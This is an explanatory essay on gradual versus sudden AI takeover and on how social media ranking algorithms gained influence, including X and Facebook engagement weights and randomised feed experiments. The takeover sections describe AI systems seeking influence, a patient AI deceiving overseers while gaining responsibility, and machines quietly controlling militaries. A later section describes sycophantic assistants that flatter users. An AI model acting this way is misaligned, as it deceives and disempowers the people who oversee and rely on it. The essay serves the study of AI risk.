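# Gradual AI takeover by many systems, and the comparison with social media

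## Sudden and gradual AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, rather than people, hold decisive influence over the world. Writers on AI risk describe two broad ways this could happen. In one, a single system far more capable than any human escapes its developers' control and within a week holds the data centres, communications networks and weapons that anyone would need to stop it. In the other, banks, ministries, power companies and armies adopt thousands of AI systems over twenty years, each because it does some job better or more cheaply than people did. No system escapes control, but by the end the systems make most of the decisions, and the officials and managers nominally in charge could not run their institutions without them.

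A sudden takeover is a seizure of decisive control in a short event that an observer could date. In a gradual takeover, AI systems gain decisive influence through many small steps, with no single seizure. Most writing on AI catastrophe has been about the sudden kind. People dispute whether the gradual kind is a separate danger, because it may only be a slower form of one of two familiar dangers: AI systems that do not do what people intend, or power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else.

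### Influence, catastrophe and alignment

Influence is the ability to change what happens in the world, through money, information, infrastructure, law or force. A system that set a central bank's interest rate might make only eight decisions a year, but it would have far more influence than a spam filter that makes millions a day. Influence matters most when it extends to critical resources, the things a society cannot run without, because people who lose control of them may also lose the means to regain it. These resources are energy, computing, finance, communications, the food supply, government and military force.

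An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes it as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. The dystopia category matters a good deal for gradual takeover, which need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent human disempowerment beside extinction and collapse, and say it could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. They require the loss to be permanent, so handing decisions to machines does not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, could replace the machines, and have institutions able to revise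 the arrangement.

It is hard to establish that a takeover is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and seems impossible to overthrow. If a catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the value of the future, nobody living under that regime can be certain that one has happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves explores defining catastrophe by expected value instead, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event would then count as a catastrophe if it destroyed most of that expected value, whatever happened later. Gradual takeover raises the same problem, and there may also be no obvious date at which to calculate the loss.

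An AI system is aligned when it does what its user or developer intends, and misaligned when it does not. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. For example, a customer-service program is slightly misaligned if it closes complaints without resolving them because its training rewarded closed complaints. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. By this definition, a whole economy could be misaligned even if every AI model in it obeyed its owner. The narrower definition doesn't apply to economies, so much of the apparent disagreement about whether "alignment" would prevent a gradual takeover is about what the word means.

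### The standard picture of a sudden takeover

Fear of machines taking control is older than the electronic computer. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it a systematic form in the 2000s. Bostrom's version centers on a superintelligence, an AI system whose abilities surpass those of humans.

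Two theses support the argument. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system will not necessarily have goals that people would endorse. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, which help with almost anything. Two examples show how a machine could harm people without malice. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It removes the humans who might turn it off, then uses their bodies and everything else as raw material. An older example, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It takes over the Earth's resources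 to build supercomputers for the job.

For the theses to lead to a takeover, the system must also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no combination of opponents could overcome. Kasirzadeh describes a feedback loop that might produce this advantage. More computing power makes the system more capable, which helps it find better ways to get computing power, and people become less able to intervene with each cycle. Unlike predators, whose numbers are limited because they run short of prey when they eat too much, the imagined superintelligence faces no such check. The system also needs wide access, because the harm spreads through the finance, manufacturing and energy systems connected to it.

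This argument is conditional, and each condition can be challenged. Resources are useful for many goals, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this does not show that every capable system must seek power or resist being switched off. Whether a system does either depends on the system and the constraints around it.

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord also takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a set of events that are bad in sum, and he calls a true existential catastrophe the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh reads this as an endorsement of the conventional view that catastrophe comes abruptly. But a decisive event need not be abrupt, and Ord separates the two elsewhere. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, shows from his treatment of climate change that he dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no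 return, even if the damage arrives much later. Ord compares locking in a mediocre future to parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at once but the harm may already be fixed. His definition therefore leaves room for a gradual takeover, provided that there is some point after which people cannot undo it, whether or not anyone notices that point.

### How fast, how many, and whether any system seeks control

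Four main accounts describe how an AI takeover could be gradual. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) fears that AI systems will become very good at hitting measurable targets that drift away from what people want, and that some will come to seek influence. Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a network of automated companies that produce and trade with one another until they use up resources people need to live. Kasirzadeh proposes that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until a shock brings it down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence because economies, cultures and states stop depending on them.

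Some of the literature roughly divides takeover scenarios by speed, with these scenarios as slow and the paperclip machine as fast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, describes them as a new class and contrasts them with conventional accounts of rapid seizure, in which it includes a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's argument, as Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it, concerns highly capable systems whose objectives conflict with human interests and whose strategies favour greater control over their surroundings. That summary does not require the takeover to be rapid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) links gradual loss of control to other traits, rating it as unintentional and as involving many agents. A single system that deliberately gathered power over ten years would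 fit neither rating.

AI takeover scenarios can differ in three separate ways: how long control takes to pass from people to machines, whether one system or many end up with it, and whether any system seeks it. On the last point, a system may plan to gain influence, or it may behave in ways that increase its influence without planning to, because companies keep and copy the versions that win larger budgets and wider permissions. Influence-seeking covers both cases. Christiano's comparisons include organisms and companies obsessed with growth, and a bacterium needs no plan to spread. Influence may also accumulate in systems that do nothing to attract it.

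The answers can combine in ways that "sudden" and "gradual" do not capture.

| Case | How fast control passes | How many systems hold it | Does any system seek it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard sudden picture | Days or weeks | One | Yes |
| One patient AI | Years | One | Yes |
| Many agents acting together | A day | Many | Yes |
| Many useful systems | Years | Many | No |
| Slow build-up, sudden seizure | Years, then days | Many | Some do |

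A patient AI could take over by behaving well, accepting more responsibility each year, and making friends in government, without ever openly grabbing power. This takeover would be gradual but would otherwise resemble that of the paperclip machine. Kulveit and colleagues, who depart from the standard scenario, describe it as possibly including a period of deception before the abrupt move. Lengthening that period from a month to a decade gives people more time to catch the system, but it does not obviously change what they should look for.

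If many agents act together in a day, the takeover is as fast as in the classic story and differs only in the number of systems. Even that number can be unclear. A thousand copies of one model with the same goal may effectively be one system to the people trying to stop them, much as an army counts as one opponent. The number can also change over time. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader imagined AI-managed companies merging because machines coordinate more easily than humans, until a single AI runs a country's whole economy and then turns on humanity.

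Takeover by many useful systems that don't aim to gain influence departs furthest from the standard picture. Kulveit and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that disempowerment could follow "without any coordinated power-seeking". The paperclip argument doesn't explain it, since no machine has a goal for which control would be useful. An account of this case has to explain what else moves influence from people to machines and keeps it there. The obvious candidates are the choices of people under competition, who each have good reason to delegate a little more.

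A slow build-up that ends in a sudden seizure is the hardest case to classify as sudden or gradual, and it makes up half of Christiano's account. For years, systems that seek influence gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off such a failure, and people quickly lose control. The takeover would look sudden, even though recovery had become impossible over a period of years. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. By the time they discover their loss of control this way, the machines may have controlled the army for some time.

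Speed therefore has to be measured separately for the growth of dependence on AI and for the final loss of control, because one can be slow and the other fast. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also combines slow and fast stages, with society weakening over a long period before a trigger makes it collapse, although such a collapse need not leave any AI system in charge.

### Four tests for a distinct pathway

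Two events can look quite different and still be the same problem. A faulty cable may set a house alight in minutes or smoulder behind a wall for a day, but the electrician's advice is the same. Other events share only their outcome. A city may flood because a dam bursts or because the sea has risen over fifty years, and engineers need to watch different instruments and build different structures to prevent each flood.

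The comparison suggests four tests for calling one route to catastrophe distinct from another.

1. It has a different cause. The test is whether removing the cause of the familiar danger would leave the new one standing. If perfectly aligned AI systems could still displace people from control, misalignment would not be the whole explanation.
2. It gives different warning signs. A laboratory can test a model for deception. Whether a ministry could still do its work without its software is a question about the ministry, and no test of the model will answer it.
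3. It needs a different remedy. Retraining or shutting down a dangerous model is one kind of response; changing who may delegate which decisions, or paying to keep a human alternative in working order, is another.
4. It leads to a different end state, for instance a living and prosperous population with no say over its future, where the familiar route ends in extinction.

Some of these tests matter more than others. The flooded city example shows that two routes can lead to the same end state and still require different preparations, so failing the last test alone would be weak evidence that two risks are the same. The remedy test matters most to people deciding how to spend a budget. If the safeguards against misaligned AI also worked against a risk with a different cause, regulators would have little reason to treat that risk separately.

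Proponents of the gradual accounts argue that gradual takeover calls for different remedies. Kasirzadeh would address a possible superintelligence with centralised controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulating harms with a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and call for research on how to measure disempowerment and protect human influence. These recommendations are evidence of a distinct risk only if they would prevent harms that existing safeguards would not.

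The fact that a pathway is distinct also does not make it likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to reverse the process each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. A gradual takeover could pass all four tests as a concept and still break down for an ordinary reason, such as a company finding its AI system unsatisfactory and going back to hiring people.

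## How social media platforms gained influence, and the comparison with AI

Social media is the closest precedent for software gaining influence over whole societies because people chose to use it. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) offered free services that people liked. Within fifteen years, newspapers, shops and political parties were changing what they wrote to suit the software that ranked posts. This happened without any program taking control of anything, and the companies stayed in charge of their software.

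### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, the software has a few thousand recent posts it could show and room for a few dozen. Most large platforms choose by engagement ranking, in which a machine-learning model trained on users' past behavior predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or watch each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds the results to give the post a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

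In spring 2023, Twitter published the weights its recommendation algorithm gives to likes, retweets and replies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this the first time a major platform had released its formula. Twitter soon revised the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet (passing a post on to one's own followers) and 13.5 for a reply. An early reading quoted in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* valued a reply at 27 times a retweet, perhaps because it used the weights from before the revision.

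Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one user. One is a friend's photo of her new dog, and the other is a stranger's claim that dog owners are selfish. The scores below use invented probabilities and the revised 2023 weights.

| Action | Weight | Dog photo: chance | Dog photo: points | Claim: chance | Claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
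| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Score | | | 0.188 | | 0.575 |

The claim scores three times as high as the photo, so it is ranked first. If a thousand similar users saw both posts, the photo would draw about 200 likes and 5 replies, and the claim about 50 likes and 40 replies. The score does not depend on whether the replies are friendly.

The real calculation had more terms than this. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that works through the 2023 formula, counts fifteen kinds of engagement, some negative, such as the chance that the user will mark a post as uninteresting. The formula covers only the stage Twitter called the heavy ranker. Pashanomics warns in *Twitter Algorithm Review* that another stage, the light ranker, may have valued likes and replies differently.

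In January 2026, X released code for a new ranking model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. On 13 August it published the weights it actually uses. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link to the post. With these weights the dog photo scores 0.145 and the claim 0.235, so the claim still scores higher, but by less than before.

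The software then adjusts the scores. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. If the user and the friend with the dog follow each other, her photo now scores 0.220 and the stranger's claim 0.176, so the photo goes first. The company's settings changed the order, while the posts and the user's habits stayed the same.

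Some of these settings are easy to misread. The weight of −234 for reporting a post to X's moderators multiplies the predicted chance that the viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. People calculated that one report must cancel 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight the predicted chance of a report would have almost no effect on the score.

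The settings also keep changing. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the fact that the algorithm did not appear to predict how long a user would pause over a post, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives a small positive weight to each second of predicted viewing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick's reading of successive releases, puts the weight for "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −47.52 by late September.

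### How platforms became hard to leave

A student who joined Facebook in 2005 gave up nothing she would have noticed. The service was free, her classmates were on it, and she could stop using it whenever she liked. Every later user made a similar choice, which made the service a little more useful to everyone else.

Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred people can form 4,950. Most of those pairs will never communicate, so the value of a network doesn't grow as fast as the number of pairs. Even so, a newcomer with a better app will struggle to attract users, because an app is less useful to people whose friends aren't on it.

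Network effects can keep people on a platform they would all rather leave. Suppose thirty friends all want to switch to another service. The first to move loses touch with the other twenty-nine, so if they can't agree to go together, they may all stay for years. This is lock-in, a state that has become too costly or difficult to reverse, and it doesn't depend on secret technology. X has released its ranking code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, but a reader commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) pointed out that a copy is worth very little without X's users.

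Organisations joined social media platforms to reach an audience and came to depend on them. Publishers hired staff to write for the feed and planned their budgets around the visitors it sent. LittleThings, an American site that specialised in cheerful stories, closed in February 2018. Its chief executive said that a change in Facebook's ranking had removed about three quarters of its unpaid traffic. Advertisers built up years of data on which messages worked with which people, and could not take it to another platform. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook advertising in July 2020, but the company's revenue still rose by 22% that quarter because millions of smaller businesses kept advertising. Politicians used the platforms to reach voters without going through journalists, and a politician who stopped would have given her rivals an advantage.

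Once all these groups depended on the feed, a company could influence them by changing how it ranked posts. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute cautions that their readership may not have grown by the same factor, because reach also depends on how users respond, and only Twitter had the data to measure it. Even so, anyone who wanted to be read had a reason to pay. Ranking may also affect opinions. A randomised experiment with nearly 5,000 American users, summarised in Nature Asia (2026), found that X's algorithmic feed shifted some political views.

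### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Users would see more from friends and family and less from businesses and publishers, and he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. A computer can't measure whether an exchange is meaningful, so Facebook counted interactions as a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people actually want. The Wall Street Journal later reported, from internal documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment.

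People comment at length when they are angry, and those who wrote for the feed soon noticed which posts spread. According to the same documents, European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks on their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. The estimate is the team's own, and politicians have reasons to blame someone else for negative campaigning, but it illustrates how ranking could alter politics without Facebook writing any of the posts. Voters who had never heard of the point system would have seen a harsher campaign because of it, and so would voters who didn't use Facebook, if the party repeated the same messages in its speeches.

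Twitter's formula had the same weakness. In 2023 Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, saw that replies were its most important signal and called it very similar to Facebook's, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an August 2026 study of 715 American users that linked replies to the spread of posts that clashed with the users' values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the company had known about the problem. He said its reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into answering, and that X had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude by favouring replies to friends. Bier described a boost of fifteen times, but JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times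 as large. Nobody outside X has confirmed how much ragebait fell.

If Bier is right, the people who ran the system knew the proxy was faulty and could correct it. Facebook's managers could also correct theirs but were reluctant to, and by then the company was treating the proxy as a goal in its own right. The internal documents describe staff proposing to remove part of the formula for all kinds of content, and Zuckerberg declining to go that far if it meant a large loss of the interactions the company was counting.

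### From feeds to AI assistants

Although a social media feed and an AI assistant look very different to users, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that both run on the same feedback loop. The service observes what a person does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, and influences what they do next, which it then observes. The paper builds on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk but deals mostly with conversations rather than the collapse of whole societies.

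| Step | In a feed | In an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, reactions, time spent on a post | Requests, corrections, confidences, return visits |
| Inference | What will interest this user | What this user wants, believes and is going through |
| Adaptation | Choosing and ordering existing posts | Writing explanations, questions and advice to fit |
| Influence | Exposure to posts and to other people's approval | Reassurance, recommendations, answers to objections |
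| Updating | New ranking signals and new choices by the user | New context or memory and the user's next request |

In one of the paper's examples, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible and breaks no rule. Over several weeks, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more of them, until the person finds it harder to consider others. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration of what to look for and don't claim that assistants generally behave this way.

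They suggest that the loop may be tighter with an assistant, with each response from the user shaping the next piece of influence more closely. A feed has to find an existing post that suits the user, while an assistant can write one and then answer the user's objections. Users will also tell an assistant why a suggestion was unwelcome, which a feed can only guess from a pause or a swipe. If the assistant keeps a memory, it can carry a guess about the user, correct or mistaken, from one conversation to another. Because people ask the same assistant about work, shopping and marriage, what it infers about one part of a person's life can affect its advice about another. Outsiders see less of this than they see of a public post, since the exchange is visible mainly to the user and the provider. Stored notes about the user would be enough for all of this, even if the underlying model didn't learn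 from the conversation.

Li and colleagues call the mapping conceptual, and say that the comparison identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. The tightening of the loop is also a hypothesis, since nobody has compared the size of the two effects. The studies Li and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks of conversation with a sycophantic assistant, which agrees with users too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. Participants in that trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Another study found that AI companions temporarily made people feel less lonely.

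### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences make AI more worrying than social media. A feed affects the world only when somebody who sees a post then votes, buys something or tells a friend. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can place an order itself, and can hold and spend money within the permissions its owner has granted. AI systems can therefore gain influence without changing anybody's mind, and evidence about how feeds alter opinions is little help in assessing that risk.

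AI can also replace workers, which may make it harder to give up than social media. A newspaper that depended on Facebook for readers still employed reporters. If Facebook had disappeared, the paper would have had less money and needed to rebuild its audience elsewhere, but it could still have produced the news. If a company replaces its accountants with an AI system, the people who knew how to do the work may have retired after ten years. To stop using the system, the company may then have to rebuild its ability to do its own accounts.

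Other differences favour AI. An assistant is useful even to someone whose friends all use a different one, so the thirty friends in the earlier example could each switch on a different day without losing anything. That makes it easier for providers to compete, and one whose product flatters or misleads users can lose those users to a competitor. A saved memory or a connection to a company's files would make switching harder, but users could take much of that with them if providers allowed it.

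People can also ask an AI assistant for help with the problem itself. It can explain the other side of a quarrel or the terms of a contract that would tie a business to one supplier, and users can check its answer with a rival system. Social media feeds don't offer similar help. How much this protects people depends on the quality of the advice. An assistant that agrees with its users too readily may wrongly reassure them that they don't rely on it too much, and a second opinion is less useful if both systems have learned the same mistakes.

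Platforms have owners, which counts against using them as a precedent for AI takeover. Musk and Zuckerberg could change their feeds at any time, so the influence that users and publishers lost went to companies and the people who run them. That is much closer to power concentration than to machines taking control. Owners can also change more than they admit. DiResta and Kramer (2026) note in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta, Facebook's parent company, said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, and then accepted new protections for teenagers under legal pressure from the states. They also present MySky, a tool that lets people on the smaller network Bluesky see how their feed works and change it.

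AI developers have the same formal power, since they can retrain or withdraw a model, but they may find that power harder to use precisely. X could lower its reply weight by changing a single number in a file, but no single number in a language model makes it flatter people. Feeds are becoming more like language models in this respect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considers X's published code less transparent than it seems. In earlier versions, anyone could see in the code that it favored Musk's own posts, whereas a Grok-based model now controls the selection. X also withholds some parts, including the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post will break its rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

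### A weak claim and a strong one

People who compare AI with social media may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that many small influences can add up to something harmful even if each one passes every safety check on individual cases. The strong claim is that such influences end with people losing control.

Li and colleagues defend a version of the weak claim, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They argue that people working on AI safety underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgment is harder to document than a dangerous answer, which can be copied and shown to a colleague. The cause of these harms is also hard to establish. If somebody becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed,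 or the person may have turned to it because they were already alone. An average across all users can also hide a group that is doing badly.

If every post in a feed is acceptable but they all express the same opinion, checking posts one at a time won't reveal the pattern. The same is true of an assistant's replies, so a company that has tested only single answers shouldn't claim that its product is safe to use every day for years. The lack of longer tests doesn't mean that the product is harmful, though. Longer studies are expensive, and the paper's main answer is to match them to the product, so that a tool for one narrow task would need far less study than a permanent personal adviser.

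For the strong claim to be true, the small influences would also have to push in the same direction instead of cancelling out, and extend beyond opinions to critical resources such as finance, energy and government. People would also have to be unable to reverse the result once they disliked it. Li and colleagues don't argue for any of these conditions. They allow that accumulated effects might contribute to a later catastrophe, but they don't assume that the harms they describe are as severe as existential ones.

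Social media supports part of the last condition, because it shows that millions of people can keep using platforms for years that many of them dislike, each for a sensible reason. It doesn't show owners losing control of their own software, since someone at both Facebook and X could still change the weights that rank posts. The argument that AI systems could gain influence that even their owners cannot take back has to rest on abilities that feeds lack.

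## What experiments on social media feeds found

The comparison between social media and AI depends on the claim that ranking algorithms have a lot of influence over people. Watching how people behave online can't establish this, because angry people may seek out angry posts. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they change the feed for randomly chosen users and compare them with users whose feed stays the same. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

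Most of these experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. Many of them measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Someone in the middle of a group who moved up by 0.1 standard deviations would typically be ahead of about 54% of it.

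### Turning the algorithm off

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. However, the researchers detected no significant change in their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

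Experiments on Facebook had similar results. When Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months, those users saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their political opinions did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

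Meta helped run these studies. It could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings, but it still controlled the feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The comparison group was therefore not using Facebook's normal ranking for part of the study.

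Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Even so, the emergency changes may explain much of the apparent benefit of ranking. *Science*, which had published Guess and colleagues' paper, printed this criticism with an editorial. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial warned that Meta's measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions.

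The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less than it weakens the idea that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. An experiment using a ranked feed that was calmer than normal might have missed some harm that the normal feed causes, but Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes and have no evidence of such harm.

A chronological feed is also a poor proxy for a world without ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the posts available on Facebook make a good feed only when they are ranked. Without ranking, users see posts from every group they have joined, and people who post all day can crowd out the rest. Guess and colleagues therefore tested whether removing ranking from an existing platform would help, but not how ranking had affected the platform and its users over the previous years.

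### Turning the algorithm on

If a ranked feed has already changed someone's opinions, taking it away for three months may not change them back, so a better test would also give a ranked feed to people who don't have one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did both with 4,965 American users of X over about seven weeks in summer 2023. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

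Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on political attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people said they supported.

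The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. By the end, a chronological feed built from the accounts they followed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not undo this, because people keep following the accounts they found through it. This persistence is mild, since users can unfollow an account at any time.

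The result for switching on the algorithm depends on about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided it, and they may respond to it differently from other users. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the lasting follows explain why the Facebook experiment detected no change in attitudes, but that remains a guess until researchers test what happens when people first get a ranked feed on Facebook.

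The timing of a trial may matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling paper, estimates that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of months, although chronological feeds reduced engagement in the large experiments. A model is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this result is a reason not to treat seven weeks on one platform as typical.

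### Changing which posts appear first

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one has many effects, some of which may cancel out. On Facebook, people with chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content but less abuse.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets were collected in February 2023, and the users rated all of them in a random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. After reading them, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

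Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. This is direct evidence that Twitter's proxy goal, engagement, differed from what people said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from each user's ratings, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more posts they already agreed with. The study's main weakness is that it recorded reactions to individual tweets immediately after people read them and did not measure whether those feelings lasted.

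In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds for a longer period. Before the 2024 US election, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

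Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the trend in American polarisation. This comparison suggests a lasting effect, but they surveyed people only a day after the experiment ended and did not measure whether the change persisted beyond that. The effect in the warmer group could also be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants reported changes in anger and sadness while using the feed, but the researchers could not detect these in the final survey.

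Reordering the posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, and 74% said they noticed no change in their experience. A platform could probably make its feed a little less hostile without losing many users. It could probably also make it more hostile, or favour one side, without most users noticing.

### Paying people to leave

Economists have also paid people to deactivate their social media accounts for a few weeks and compared them with people who kept theirs. Hunt Allcott and his co-authors helped to establish this method. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though this result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

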